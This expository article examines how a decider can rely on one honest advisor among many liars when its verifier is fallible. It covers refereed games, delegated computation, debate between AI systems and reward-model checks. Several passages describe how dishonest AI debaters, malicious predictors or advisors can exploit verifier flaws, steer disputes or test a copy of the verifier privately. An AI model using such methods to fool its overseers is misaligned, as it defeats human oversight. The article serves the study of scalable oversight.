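# Fallible verifiers and the guarantee that one honest advisor is enough

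## The guarantee that one honest advisor is enough, and the terms used here

The one-honest-advisor guarantee is a claim from theoretical computer science about acting on advice from untrusted sources. A decider, which may be a person, a company or a program, has to choose an answer or an action but cannot practically work it out alone. It asks n advisors. Of these, h are honest, meaning that they give the right answer and follow the agreed protocol. The other m = n − h are dishonest. They may answer however they like and may coordinate, and the decider does not know which advisors are honest. The claim is that the decider still ends with the right answer whenever h is at least 1, even if n is a thousand.

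The guarantee relies on a verifier, a procedure that accepts or rejects a piece of advice and takes much less work than producing the advice. A test suite is a verifier for programs, and a proof checker is one for mathematical proofs. A human judge can also serve as a verifier, as can a reward model, a neural network trained to score another network's answers. If the verifier accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, one honest advisor is enough no matter how many others lie. Real verifiers make mistakes, so how much of the guarantee still holds depends on how often they make them, on which answers, and on whether an advisor can cause them deliberately.

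### Voting and checking

Factoring large numbers shows the difference a verifier makes. In 1876 Édouard Lucas proved that 2^67 − 1, a number of 21 digits, is not prime, but his proof did not yield the factors. Frank Nelson Cole found them after what he later called "three years of Sundays". In 1903 he presented them to the American Mathematical Society by working out 2^67 − 1 on one side of a blackboard and multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on the other. The results matched. The search had taken years, but the audience could check the answer in less than an hour without having to trust Cole.

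Suppose a decider asks ten advisors for a factor of this number. Nine conspire to name 193,707,723, and the tenth, who is honest, names 193,707,721. A decider that cannot divide numbers this large can only count the answers, and the count is nine to one for the wrong one. To be safe by counting, it needs an honest majority, meaning that more than half of the advisors are honest. With ten advisors, that means at least six, who would outvote the four liars if they all named the same factor.

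Cleverer questioning does not get around this limit. Mathematicians have studied it as a puzzle about knights, who always tell the truth, and spies, who can lie or tell the truth. The only question allowed is to ask one person whether another is a knight or a spy. *Knights, spies, games and ballot sequences* (2009) gives a short argument for why a majority of knights is enough. Take ten people, at most four of them spies, and ask nine of them about the tenth. If the majority opinion were wrong, at least five people would have lied, but at most four can. *Searching for knights and spies* (2014) states that without a strict majority of knights, a questioner may ask every permitted question and still not be certain of anyone's identity. With five knights and five spies, for example, the spies can call one another knights and call the knights spies. The knights' answers follow the same pattern,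 so the questioner cannot tell which group is honest.

A vote can find the right answer without an honest majority if the liars don't coordinate. For example, if eight dishonest advisors name eight different numbers and two honest ones agree, the honest answer gets the most votes. But a guarantee has to hold even when the liars coordinate, and in that case voting is reliable only if most of the advisors are honest.

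If the same decider can divide, it can check each answer. It divides 2^67 − 1 by each number, finds that 193,707,721 divides it evenly and 193,707,723 does not, and keeps 193,707,721. Ninety more liars would add at most ninety divisions. Checking also helps if all ten advisors lie, because every answer fails and the decider knows that it has no correct answer, whereas a vote would produce a unanimous wrong one.

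Even here the check needs some care, because 1 and 2^67 − 1 both divide 2^67 − 1. A decider that checks only whether the division leaves no remainder will accept "1" from an advisor who has done no work. The verifier has to test for exactly what the decider wants, which is a factor strictly between 1 and 2^67 − 1.

Researchers in distributed computing have names for these assumptions. Decentralized Thoughts' *The threshold adversary* (2019) lists three common limits on how many of n parties an adversary may corrupt: fewer than n, called "dishonest majority" or "anytrust"; fewer than n/2, called "dishonest minority"; and fewer than n/3. With ten parties, these limits allow nine, four and three corrupt ones. In the factoring example, division lets the decider tolerate nine liars, while a vote tolerates four.

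Several fields rely on the guarantee, each with its own kind of verifier. In outsourced computation, *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) describes a framework in which a weak client hires several servers and can find the correct result "as long as even a single server is honest". In machine learning, *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* starts from n predictors, of which one is good and the rest "may be arbitrarily evil", and asks a human when the predictors with good records disagree. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes the same idea with 100 experts. Debate between AI systems is a related case, which *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) describes as competing AI agents arguing to help a weaker referee, human or machine, reach a sound decision. On blockchains, a program can act as the referee, as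 in *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts*. The fault proofs that secure some Ethereum rollups (networks that process transactions away from the main chain and post the results to it) depend on one honest challenger to dispute a false result.

### Two error rates

None of these referees is as reliable as long division, and two error rates measure how unreliable a verifier is. The false-acceptance rate, s, is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, given that the answer is wrong. The false-rejection rate, c, is the probability that it rejects an answer, given that the answer is right. In the theory of proofs, s is called soundness error and c is called completeness error. Checking a proposed factor by division has s = c = 0 if the division is done correctly and trivial factors are excluded.

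The same pair appears in machine learning under other names. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automated verifier replaces human graders, and the model earns a reward when the verifier accepts its answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe such a verifier by its false-positive rate (how often it accepts wrong answers) and its false-negative rate (how often it rejects right ones). They keep the rates separate because the two can differ, and one of the two training corrections they derive needs only the false-negative rate.

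With a single honest advisor, the false rejection rate c is as dangerous as the false acceptance rate s, which lets liars through. The guarantee depends on one right answer passing the check, and if the verifier rejects that answer, there is no other. With h = 1, the decider therefore succeeds with probability at most 1 − c, however good the verifier is at catching lies, unless a liar happens to give a right answer. A decider that votes among six honest advisors and four dishonest ones does not have this weakness, because no single rejection can remove the right answer from consideration.

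If the decider checks all ten answers instead of stopping at the first that passes, it can detect either error alone, but it can miss the two together. If the verifier rejects the honest answer and all the false ones, the decider sees ten rejections and knows that something has gone wrong. If the verifier accepts the honest answer and one false answer, the decider sees two incompatible answers pass and knows that there was an error. In either case it can turn to a trusted fallback, if it has one. A trusted fallback is a resource-intensive source of right answers, such as a human expert or a full recomputation. But if the verifier rejects the honest answer and accepts exactly one false answer, the decider sees one acceptance and nine rejections, just as it would if the verifier had made no errors.

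Neither rate is very informative alone, because a verifier can achieve c = 0 by accepting everything or s = 0 by rejecting everything. Making a given check stricter usually lowers s and raises c. For example, a test suite that requires output in one exact format accepts fewer wrong programs but also rejects some correct ones because of a trailing space.

The soundness error s can refer to different rates. In the theory of proofs, it is a worst-case rate, because the bound on it has to hold for every false statement and every prover, including one that ignores the protocol and has unlimited computing power. An engineer who measures s usually collects some wrong answers, runs the verifier on them and reports the share that passed, which is an average over those particular answers. Soundness error can also describe a whole procedure. In their definition of a refereed learning protocol, Canetti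 and colleagues use the term for the probability that the entire exchange, with one honest prover and one arbitrary one, ends in a worse choice than the protocol promises. For a single check, the worst case and the average can differ greatly, and how much depends on where the verifier's errors come from.

### Three kinds of verifier error

Tests for prime numbers show every kind of error that matters here. Cryptographic software needs large primes and sometimes gets them from another party. That party is the advisor, the number it claims is prime is the answer, and a quick test is the verifier.

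Some errors are random slips that occur independently at each check, so repeating the check guards against them. The widely used Miller–Rabin primality test picks a random number, called a base, and uses it to test an arithmetical condition that every prime satisfies. A composite number can also satisfy the condition, but for at most about a quarter of the possible bases. Each round uses a new random base, so a composite passes t rounds with probability at most (1/4)^t, which is less than one in a trillion after twenty rounds. Primes always pass, so c is zero. A tired human judge who misreads a line makes the same kind of slip, and would probably not misread it on another day.

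Other errors are fixed flaws, where the verifier returns the same wrong verdict on the same answer every time. The older Fermat test, which also tries different bases, has such a flaw. Some composites, the Carmichael numbers, satisfy its condition for every base with which they share no factor. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. If a large Carmichael number has only large factors, very few bases share a factor with it, so more rounds barely help the decider. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found a fixed flaw in how Intel's Pentium processor did division. It returned slightly wrong quotients for certain pairs of numbers because entries were missing from a table inside the chip. *Byte* magazine estimated that this affected about one in nine billion divisions of random numbers. Repeating an affected division on the same chip would have given the same wrong result.

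Whether an error is a slip or a fixed flaw can depend on an implementation detail. The quarter bound for Miller–Rabin requires random bases. If a programmer always uses the same short list of bases, the test becomes deterministic, and some composites pass it on every run. *Primality Testing Revisited*, which describes experience with the test in the computer algebra system Axiom, cites a 29-digit example, the product of two 15-digit factors, that Jaeschke reported in 1991.

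A fixed flaw does limited harm if answers hit it only by accident, but the third kind of error arises when an advisor looks for the flaw. Suppose a verifier accepts one in a million wrong answers, always the same ones. Then s is one in a million for advisors whose honest mistakes are scattered at random, but 1 for an advisor who has found one of those answers and submits it. An exploit is a method that an advisor can find and deliberately use to make the verifier accept a wrong answer. A verifier is gameable if it has an exploit within an advisor's reach.

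In *Prime and Prejudice*, Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018) measured this gap in real software by examining how the prime tests in a range of cryptographic libraries handled numbers from a malicious party instead of a random generator. The documentation of OpenSSL, one of the most widely used libraries, gave an error rate below 2^−80, but the researchers constructed 2,048-bit composites that its default test declared prime with probability 1/16. This happened because the developers had calculated the number of rounds for random candidates, most of which are far easier to detect than the quarter bound suggests, and not because of a bug in the arithmetic. Their calculation gives fewer rounds for larger numbers. At this size it gives two, after which the quarter bound allows an error probability of exactly 1/16. Several other libraries drew their bases from a fixed list, and for these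 the researchers built composites that passed every time, however many rounds the user requested. Some maintainers changed their tests after hearing of the results.

Both 2^−80 and 1/16 are correct values of s for the same verifier. The only difference is who supplies the answers, and the one-honest-advisor guarantee covers the case where dishonest advisors supply them. A low average error rate is therefore weak evidence for the guarantee unless somebody has also tried hard to break the verifier.

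An exploit also spreads more easily than a slip. If nine dishonest advisors submit the same doctored composite and the verifier accepts it each time, the result is a shared error, meaning a mistake that several advisors, or several runs of a verifier, make together from a single cause. The decider then learns no more from nine acceptances than from one. The decider also can't settle the matter by counting the advisors behind each accepted answer, because that is a vote, which one honest advisor would lose to nine dishonest ones.

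## Proofs that one honest advisor is enough, and what each assumes of the verifier

Computer scientists have proved the one-honest-advisor guarantee in several settings. In most of these proofs, the decider uses the disagreement between advisors to find a small question that the dispute depends on. The verifier answers only that question, so the decider never checks a whole answer. Proofs of this kind exist for delegated computation, learning from predictors and debate between AI systems. They differ in what the small question is and what the verifier must be able to do to answer it.

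### Refereed games

*The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990) compares the decider to a judge who hears two lawyers. Both lawyers know the case in detail, but the judge has little time. One lawyer wins if the judge learns the facts. The other has to fool the judge, who does not know which lawyer is which. In the mathematical version, the lawyers are oracles with unlimited computing power, and the judge is a verifier limited to polynomial time, which means its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question.

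Their simplest protocol handles questions where a "yes" has a short proof, known as a witness. For the question "Does this number have a factor between one thousand and one million?", the witness is the factor. The verifier asks every oracle for a witness and checks each one it receives. It answers yes if any witness passes and no otherwise, because the honest oracle would have sent a witness if one existed. False rejections are therefore more harmful here than in the factoring example, where ten rejections at least served as a warning. If the verifier rejects the only genuine witness, it wrongly answers no and gets no warning.

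Many questions have no short proof in either direction. For example, a position in a board game may be a win for White with perfect play, but a full proof must cover every reply Black could make. Feige and colleagues have the oracles play the game. The verifier asks both oracles who wins. If they disagree, the one that named White plays White and the other plays Black, while the verifier updates the board and passes on each new position. The honest oracle wins because it named the side that can win and knows the winning reply to every move. A 200-move game takes the verifier only 200 small updates, though the number of possible games is astronomical. The verifier must know the rules perfectly, because an oracle that could get one illegal move past it might win from a lost position.

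Feige and colleagues showed that this method can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Kol and Raz (2014) describe later results in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*. Feige and Kilian proved that if the verifier can question two competing provers privately, a single round is enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, the method can solve exactly the problems in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

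With n oracles, the verifier picks two that disagree, has them play each other, discards the loser and repeats. The honest oracle never loses, so after at most n − 1 games only oracles that agree with it are left. The verifier doesn't conclude that a discarded oracle's answer was wrong, because a dishonest oracle can name the right winner and then lose on purpose to discredit that answer. Discarding works only if the verifier knows which oracle sent each message. For anonymous messages, Feige and colleagues built a more elaborate game in which the verifier keeps a grid of up to n by n positions and never has to identify a cheater.

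They also showed that the honest advisor need not be a separate party. Suppose the decider has one source that answers correctly 1% of the time. If the decider asks it the same question 2,000 times, the chance that every answer is wrong is 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. The decider can then treat the 2,000 answers as 2,000 advisors, at least one of them honest. This works if the source's errors are random, but not if a fixed flaw makes it fail every time.

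### Binary search over a computation

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum applied refereed games to ordinary programs in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) and then in *Refereed delegation of computation*. Suppose a client hires two servers to run a program of 1,024 steps, and they return different results. Each server has recorded the state of its machine (the contents of memory and its place in the program) after every step. The records start from the same input and end differently, so the client can use binary search to find a step where they first diverge. In the example below, the dishonest server ran 700 steps correctly and falsified everything from step 701 on.

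| Round | State compared | Do the records match? | Divergence lies between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | yes | 512 and 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | no | 512 and 768 |
| 3 | 640 | yes | 640 and 768 |
| 4 | 704 | no | 640 and 704 |
| 5 | 672 | yes | 672 and 704 |
| 6 | 688 | yes | 688 and 704 |
| 7 | 696 | yes | 696 and 704 |
| 8 | 700 | yes | 700 and 704 |
| 9 | 702 | no | 700 and 702 |
| 10 | 701 | no | 700 and 701 |

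After ten rounds, the servers' records match at state 700 and differ at state 701. The client runs step 701 itself from state 700 and discards the server whose record does not match the result. Doubling the length of the program adds one round, so a program of about a trillion steps needs forty rounds, and the client still runs only one step itself.

The search works whatever the dishonest server reports. In every round, the servers agree on the state at the start of the remaining interval and disagree on the state at its end. Because one server is honest, the agreed state is correct, and so is the honest server's version of the end state. The dishonest server can choose which step the search ends on by choosing where its record starts to differ, but its record of that step will always be wrong.

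A machine's state can fill gigabytes, so the servers send short fingerprints of it, called hashes. The hash function must be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can in practice find two different inputs with the same hash. To run step 701, the client needs only the few memory cells that the step uses. The servers arrange their hashes in a Merkle tree, where each hash covers the two below it, so a server can prove the content of one cell among a billion by sending about thirty hashes. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) describes the search as a walk down such a tree, from a node where the two servers' hashes differ to the block of data that causes the difference. If a dishonest server could find collisions, it could agree to the hash of the correct state 700 and then reveal a false memory cell, and the client would run step 701 correctly but on false data.

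The guarantee therefore assumes a limit on the dishonest server's computing power. Feige and colleagues needed no such limit, and allowed their cheating oracles to break any cryptosystem. *Refereed delegation of computation* also contains a one-round protocol without this assumption, but only for computations that many processors could do quickly in parallel. Kol and Raz showed how such protocols can reduce communication by using more rounds. For a circuit of depth d (the length of the longest chain of operations that depend on one another), r rounds require communication of about d^(1/r), ignoring logarithmic factors. At a depth of 10,000, this is 10,000 units in one round, 100 in two and 10 in four. To check the result, the client computes the value of an encoded version of the input at one random point, and a small probability of error remains.

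The client must also execute a single step correctly, which is harder for real processors than for textbook machines. The 2011 work includes a prototype, Quin, that adapted the protocol to x86 processors and Windows programs. The researchers tested it on live cloud servers.

The honest server's record also has to match what the client computes, and in machine learning it may not. *Verde* (2025) applies refereed delegation to machine learning so that a client can catch, for example, a server that trains a model for less time than it claims. But computers round decimal numbers, and the rounded sum of a long list depends on the order of addition. Different chips may add in different orders, so two honest servers can produce slightly different records, and a client that reruns the disputed step on a third chip may reject an honest server over a rounding difference.

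With more than two servers, the client can run the same kind of tournament as in the board game. Ten servers need at most nine searches, which for the 1,024-step program means at most ninety rounds and nine single-step checks. The honest server has to win every search it takes part in, so a small chance of error in each check can add up. Fault proofs on Ethereum rollups use a form of this search in production.

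### Comparing two models with one experiment

A program determines its own right answer, so the client can always rerun a step. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti and colleagues studied a case where the right answer can be found only by checking the outside world. For example, a researcher has two models that predict how proteins interact and wants the one that makes fewer errors, but checking each prediction requires an expensive experiment. Two provers offer to help, and one of them is honest.

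With high probability, the researcher can provably choose a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better model, for any ε above zero. This takes a single experiment if the provers can run experiments of their own. With only one untrusted prover, the researcher would need to know the truth for almost every possible input to get the same precision.

Only inputs on which the models disagree matter, because elsewhere the models are both right or both wrong. Such inputs may be too rare to find by random sampling, so the provers find them and the researcher uses each prover to check the other. Suppose the inputs are the 1,024 strings of ten bits. One prover claims that the models disagree on 40 inputs, 25 starting with 0 and 15 starting with 1. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and the other prover names that half. The researcher repeats this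 within the named half, and after ten rounds one input is left. The researcher runs both models on it to see whether they disagree. To sample a disagreement at random, the researcher draws a number from 1 to 40, say 17, and the provers name the 17th disagreement in a fixed order. The researcher then uses the same counting method to confirm that exactly 16 come before it.

The researcher then asks the provers for the true answer for each sampled input as well. When they first disagree, the researcher runs one experiment to see which prover is right and relies on that prover from then on. The proof of this step assumes that the source of truth is deterministic, but the results of laboratory experiments often vary. One wrong reading in this experiment would lead the researcher to discard the honest prover and take all the remaining answers from the dishonest one.

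The researcher must also be able to choose what to test. Canetti and colleagues considered a learner that receives only random examples with their true answers. A dishonest prover can then behave as if the worse model were perfect, and nobody can refute it until the learner receives an example that model gets wrong. Limiting the extra error to one in a thousand takes at least about a thousand examples.

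If some errors are more serious than others, the result's factor of 1 + ε becomes 3 + ε. The provers may also need exponential time, and Canetti and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no fully general protocol with this kind of guarantee can avoid this. Provers can work efficiently in special cases, such as when each model depends on a few known bits of the input. The definition requires one prover to follow the protocol, but Canetti and colleagues note that such protocols often seem to keep their guarantees when both provers are self-interested and have opposing goals.

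### Learning which predictor is good

A decider that faces a long series of questions can also learn from its advisors' records. Suppose n advisors answer yes-or-no questions, one of them is always right, and the decider learns the correct answer after each question. Under the halving algorithm, the decider follows the majority of the advisors that have never been wrong. Each time the decider makes a mistake, at least half of those advisors were wrong and are dropped, so at most n/2^k remain after k mistakes. The advisor that is always right is never dropped, so n/2^k is at least 1 and k is at most log2 n. With 1,024 advisors, of which 1,023 are bad, the decider makes at most ten mistakes, however long the series is. The decider takes a majority vote each time but doesn't need most advisors to be honest, because an advisor loses its vote after its first wrong answer.

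Here the verifier is whatever tells the decider the correct answer afterwards. If this feedback is wrong even once, the good predictor is permanently removed and the bound no longer holds. A variant, the weighted majority algorithm of Littlestone and Warmuth, halves a predictor's voting weight after each error instead of removing the predictor. If the best of n predictors makes m errors, the decider makes at most about 2.4 × (m + log2 n). Five wrong pieces of feedback would count as five errors by the good predictor. With 1,024 predictors, the decider would then make at most 36 mistakes as judged by the feedback, and at most 41 actual mistakes. The algorithm can therefore tolerate a fixed number of verifier errors. But if the feedback is wrong on one question in twenty, m grows with the length of the series, and so does the bound.

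For some decisions even ten mistakes are too many. The decider could instead ask a human before acting whenever the remaining predictors disagree. This avoids all mistakes if the human is always right, but each consultation may eliminate only one predictor, so 1,024 predictors could require 1,023 consultations. Jessica Taylor's *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* takes this approach but scores predictors instead of eliminating them outright. Taylor hoped to prove that the number of consultations would be not much more than linear in the number of predictors, but the post contains no proof.

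Taylor's main concern was who gets to choose the human's questions. Paul Christiano had suggested searching for questions on which the predictors disagree and putting those to the human. A malicious predictor could exploit this by disagreeing on some strange question that causes harm when the human sees it. Under Taylor's scheme, questions arrive one at a time from ordinary use, so a malicious predictor can wait for a question that suits it but cannot write one. The human sees a question only if predictors with good records disagree about it significantly.

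The predictors may still disagree when there is no time to ask. Taylor's partial remedy is to look ahead for questions that are likely to come up and settle the disputed ones early. The search has to be weak, meaning that it doesn't inspect the predictors' internal workings or go through a huge number of possibilities, because a stronger search could find questions that a malicious predictor had prepared.

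The scheme treats the human's answer as correct, which it is by definition when the aim is to imitate the human, as Taylor's stated aim is. Using the scheme to find the truth requires the further assumption that the human knows it. If the human has a misconception, a truthful predictor loses points each time the subject comes up, while one that has learned the misconception gains them. Eventually all the predictors with good records may share the misconception, and the scheme will stop asking the human about it because they no longer disagree.

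### Debate with a human judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. As in a board game, the possible moves, here arguments and replies, form an enormous tree, but the judge reads only one path through it, the debate that takes place. If a single AI system gives the answer and a polynomial-time judge checks it, the judge can settle questions that have a short witness, because the system can supply the witness. With two debaters who play optimally, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE. The theorem assumes that the judge always names the right winner at the end of the path, and the paper proposed experiments to find out how well people do this.

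Optimal play can require the honest debater to do an impractical amount of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) addressed this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, where the honest debater's work is roughly proportional to the work the task itself requires. They model the task as a computation that sometimes relies on human judgment. For example, a review of a large archive might involve 1,024 judgment calls. One debater writes out the whole review and predicts what the human would say at each call. The other points to a step it considers wrong, and the human judges only that step.

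People do not always give the same answer twice, and the theorem allows for this. For each question, the human says "yes" with some fixed probability, and the debaters argue about these probabilities. The task must not be too sensitive to them. Its sensitivity is K if shifting every probability by one percentage point shifts the probability of the final result by at most K points. The number of human judgments needed grows with K² and does not depend directly on the length of the task. For K = 10, it is on the order of a hundred. But if a single wrong call anywhere in the archive review could reverse the result, K could be as high as 1,024. K² would then exceed a million, and the debate would need more human judgments than asking the human all 1,024 questions.

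Random variation of this kind averages out over repeated judgments, but bias does not. Suppose people answer "yes" 90% of the time to a question whose right answer is "no". The theorem defines correctness by the human's own probabilities, so 90% is the correct value for that step. A debater that predicts 90% counts as honest, and one that insists on "no" loses. The proof guarantees that the debate reproduces what the human's judgments imply, which is sure to be the truth only if those judgments are right on average at every step that matters.

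### When the honest side cannot find the flaw

In refereed delegation, the honest server has run the whole program and can compare its record with the other server's at any point. A debater, however, may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. A dishonest debater can present a long argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano (2020) named this the obfuscated arguments problem, after experiments in which people acted as debaters.

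For example, suppose N is the product of two 300-digit primes, and the judge can divide but cannot follow a primality test. The honest debater knows from such a test that N is composite. The dishonest debater claims that N is prime because no number from 2 up to the square root of N divides it. It splits this range into 1,024 parts and claims that each part contains no divisor. Exactly one of these subclaims is false, but the honest debater has no practical way to tell which. If it did, it could factor N by repeating the search about a hundred times, each time within the false part, and no known method can factor a number of this size. If it guesses, it has one chance in 1,024 of choosing the false subclaim, and would then have to guess again within that part. The judge cannot just believe a debater who says that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about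 a sound argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) responded with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater, the prover, divides an argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim, and the process repeats until the human can judge what remains. In the example, an honest estimator can give every subclaim a probability of 1,023/1,024. These estimates imply that about one subclaim is false, so the argument fails to establish that N is prime. The prover does not know where the divisor is either, so it cannot reliably pick an estimate that is wrong in a particular direction. The honest side can therefore win without finding the flaw, and by the theorem it needs only about as much computing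 power as its opponent.

The protocol makes an honest prover's task harder. If N really is prime and an honest prover presents the same 1,024-part argument, a dishonest estimator can again give each subclaim a probability of 1,023/1,024. Together these estimates cast doubt on a true conclusion, but each one is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little for a human judge to detect. The theorem therefore covers only stable arguments, where small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims do not change the conclusion. An honest prover has to find a stable argument for its claim, and nobody has shown that most important true claims have one. Prover-estimator debate solves the obfuscation problem for claims that have one, but it does not correct for a biased judge, because human judgment still settles the last subclaim.

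### Who chooses the question the verifier answers

Each of these proofs reduces a large question to a small one and assumes that the verifier answers the small one correctly. The reduction leaves the verifier little to check, but it also makes each check matter more. In the 1,024-step computation, the client's verdict on a single step determines which server's result it accepts.

A dishonest advisor can often influence which small question the verifier must answer. Suppose the client's processor has a flaw like the Pentium's and computes one of the 1,024 steps wrongly. A dishonest server that knows this can run the program correctly up to that step, report the same wrong value that the client's processor will produce, and continue from there. The binary search leads to the flawed step, the client reruns it, and the result matches the dishonest server's record, so the client discards the honest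 server. The dishonest server wins every time, even though the client's processor gets fewer than one step in a thousand wrong. Taylor's scheme limits this by keeping the predictors from writing the questions, though they can still wait for one that the human gets wrong. The other proofs need the verifier to have a low false-acceptance rate on every question that a dishonest advisor can steer the dispute towards.

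## How a small error rate grows over many checks

A decider in regular use gives dishonest advisors many chances to get a wrong answer accepted. Suppose it makes T decisions, and m dishonest advisors each submit one wrong answer per decision. The verifier checks T × m wrong answers and accepts each with probability s. The chance that it accepts at least one is at most the sum of the separate chances, T × m × s (the union bound).

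If the verifier checks m = 9 wrong answers in each of T = 10,000 decisions and accepts each with probability s = 0.001, it accepts 90 of the 90,000 wrong answers on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance reaches 50% after 77 decisions. To hold the total risk over all 10,000 decisions to 1%, s can be at most 0.01/90,000, or about 1.1 in ten million, which is 9,000 times lower than the original 0.001.

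The union bound holds whether or not the errors are independent. If all nine liars submit the same wrong answer and the verifier treats identical answers alike, it still accepts 90 wrong submissions on average, but they fall in about 10 decisions instead of the nearly 90 expected with independent errors. The bound does require a value of s that holds for the answers the liars choose. An average over randomly collected wrong answers is not enough, as the prime tests in cryptographic libraries showed.

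A false acceptance doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, because a decider that checks all the answers can use its trusted fallback when the accepted answers conflict. Suppose the tenth advisor is honest, c is 2%, and errors are independent. A false answer would then be the only one accepted in about two of the 10,000 decisions. But the decider would need the fallback in almost 300, mostly because the verifier had rejected all ten answers.

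It is also hard to confirm that a verifier's error rate is as low as 1.1 in ten million. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing the verifier on about 27 million wrong answers without it accepting any. That is feasible for a primality test but not for a human judge. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly concluded that statistical testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates needed for software on which lives depend. They also concluded that experiments cannot establish, at those failure rates, that separately written programs fail independently.

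### What repetition buys

If the verifier's errors are independent slips, the decider can make s very low by repeating the check. If an answer must pass all three of three checks, a false-acceptance rate of 0.001 falls to 0.001³, or one in a billion. But a false-rejection rate of 2% rises to 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, because a right answer has three chances to fail. Accepting an answer that passes most of the checks lowers both rates, though it takes more checks to bring s down as far.

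| Rule for accepting an answer | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate | Expected false acceptances in 90,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes one check | 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 90 |
| Passes all of three | 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 0.00009 |
| Passes two of three | 3 in a million | 0.12% | 0.27 |
| Passes three of five | 1 in 100 million | 0.008% | 0.0009 |

Even in the theory of proofs, the independence of checks has to be proved. Austrin, Håstad and Pass (2018), in *On the Power of Many One-Bit Provers*, studied a verifier that asks each of several provers one question and gets one bit back from each. With eleven provers it runs ten tests, and cheating provers pass any single test about half the time. If the tests were independent, cheaters would pass all ten about once in 1,024 attempts. But every test uses the eleventh prover's answer to the same random question, so cheaters might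 pass all ten half the time. Before they could multiply the probabilities, Austrin and colleagues had to show that for almost every choice of that question, each test still catches cheaters about half the time.

Repeating a check does not help when the checker has a fixed flaw. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, cites an audit of answer checkers for mathematics. The audit found a checker that accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. If the correct answer is 48,213, it accepts 48,214 every time.

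Most verifiers probably make both kinds of error, and the fixed flaws limit how far repeated checks can lower the error rate. Suppose that of the 0.001, slips account for 0.0009 and fixed flaws for 0.0001. Requiring three passes reduces the contribution from slips to less than one in a billion, but s falls only to 0.0001, and the decider still expects nine false acceptances in 90,000 checks. To lower the rate further, the decider has to repair the flaws or add a second verifier that does not share them.

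### Retries

If a dishonest advisor may try again after a rejection, its chance of eventually being accepted grows with the number of attempts. With 1,000 independent attempts at s = 0.001, it is accepted at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. With 3,000 attempts, the probability is 95%.

The decider can limit the number of attempts, but honest advisors need retries too. If errors are slips and each advisor may make R attempts, the false-acceptance rate rises from s to about R × s, while the false-rejection rate falls from c to c^R. With s = 0.1% and c = 2%, allowing one retry doubles the false-acceptance rate to 0.2% and cuts the false-rejection rate to 0.04%. This is a good trade for a decider that makes few decisions and has only one honest advisor.

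A dishonest advisor can exploit slips by submitting the same wrong answer repeatedly. To exploit a fixed flaw, it has to vary the answer until it finds one that the verifier always accepts. An advisor with a copy of the verifier can do this in private, testing about a thousand wrong answers on average before one passes, and then submit only that one. The decider never sees the failed attempts, so neither a limit on attempts nor a record of past failures offers any protection. The guarantee also relies on checks taking little effort, which usually makes it easy for an advisor to run a thousand of them.

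Randomness that the advisor cannot predict removes this advantage. If a composite number passed the Miller–Rabin test on the advisor's computer, the decider's computer tests it again with new random bases, and the number is no more likely to pass than it was the first time.

Repeated attempts to fool a real verifier are rarely independent. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, an attacker got a wrong program past the tests on 18.4% of tasks with one attempt and 28.5% with repeated attempts. If the attempts had been independent, two would have been enough to reach 33%.

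### Long arguments

False rejections matter most in long arguments. Suppose an honest advisor presents an argument of 100 steps, the verifier checks each step, and the decider accepts the argument only if every step passes. With a false rejection rate of c = 0.01 per step, the decider accepts the argument with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%.

A liar needs only one false step and can make the other 99 true. Under the strict rule this doesn't help much, because the true steps are as likely to be rejected as those in an honest argument, and the false step must also pass. With s = 0.001, the liar succeeds about four times in 10,000. But the strict rule also rejects almost two thirds of honest arguments, so the decider will probably relax it. If the decider allows up to three rejected steps, honest arguments pass 98% of the time. The liar's argument then passes 92% of the time even if the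 verifier always rejects the false step, because that step can be one of the three.

If the errors are slips, rechecking each rejected step works much better than forgiving it. The verifier then rejects a true step only if it errs twice, which has probability 0.0001, so an honest argument of 100 steps passes 99% of the time. The chance of accepting a false step only doubles, to 0.002. If the errors are fixed flaws, rechecking doesn't help the honest advisor, because an argument containing a step that the verifier always rejects will fail every time. A liar who knows of a false step that the verifier always accepts can build the argument around it.

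The binary search in refereed delegation also keeps these errors from accumulating. If the client had to judge all 1,024 steps of the program with an error rate of c = 0.01 per step, an honest record would pass every check with probability 0.99^1024, about one in 29,000. Because the search narrows the dispute to one step, the client makes only one such judgment, and the honest server passes it 99% of the time.

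### Learning from a verifier that makes mistakes

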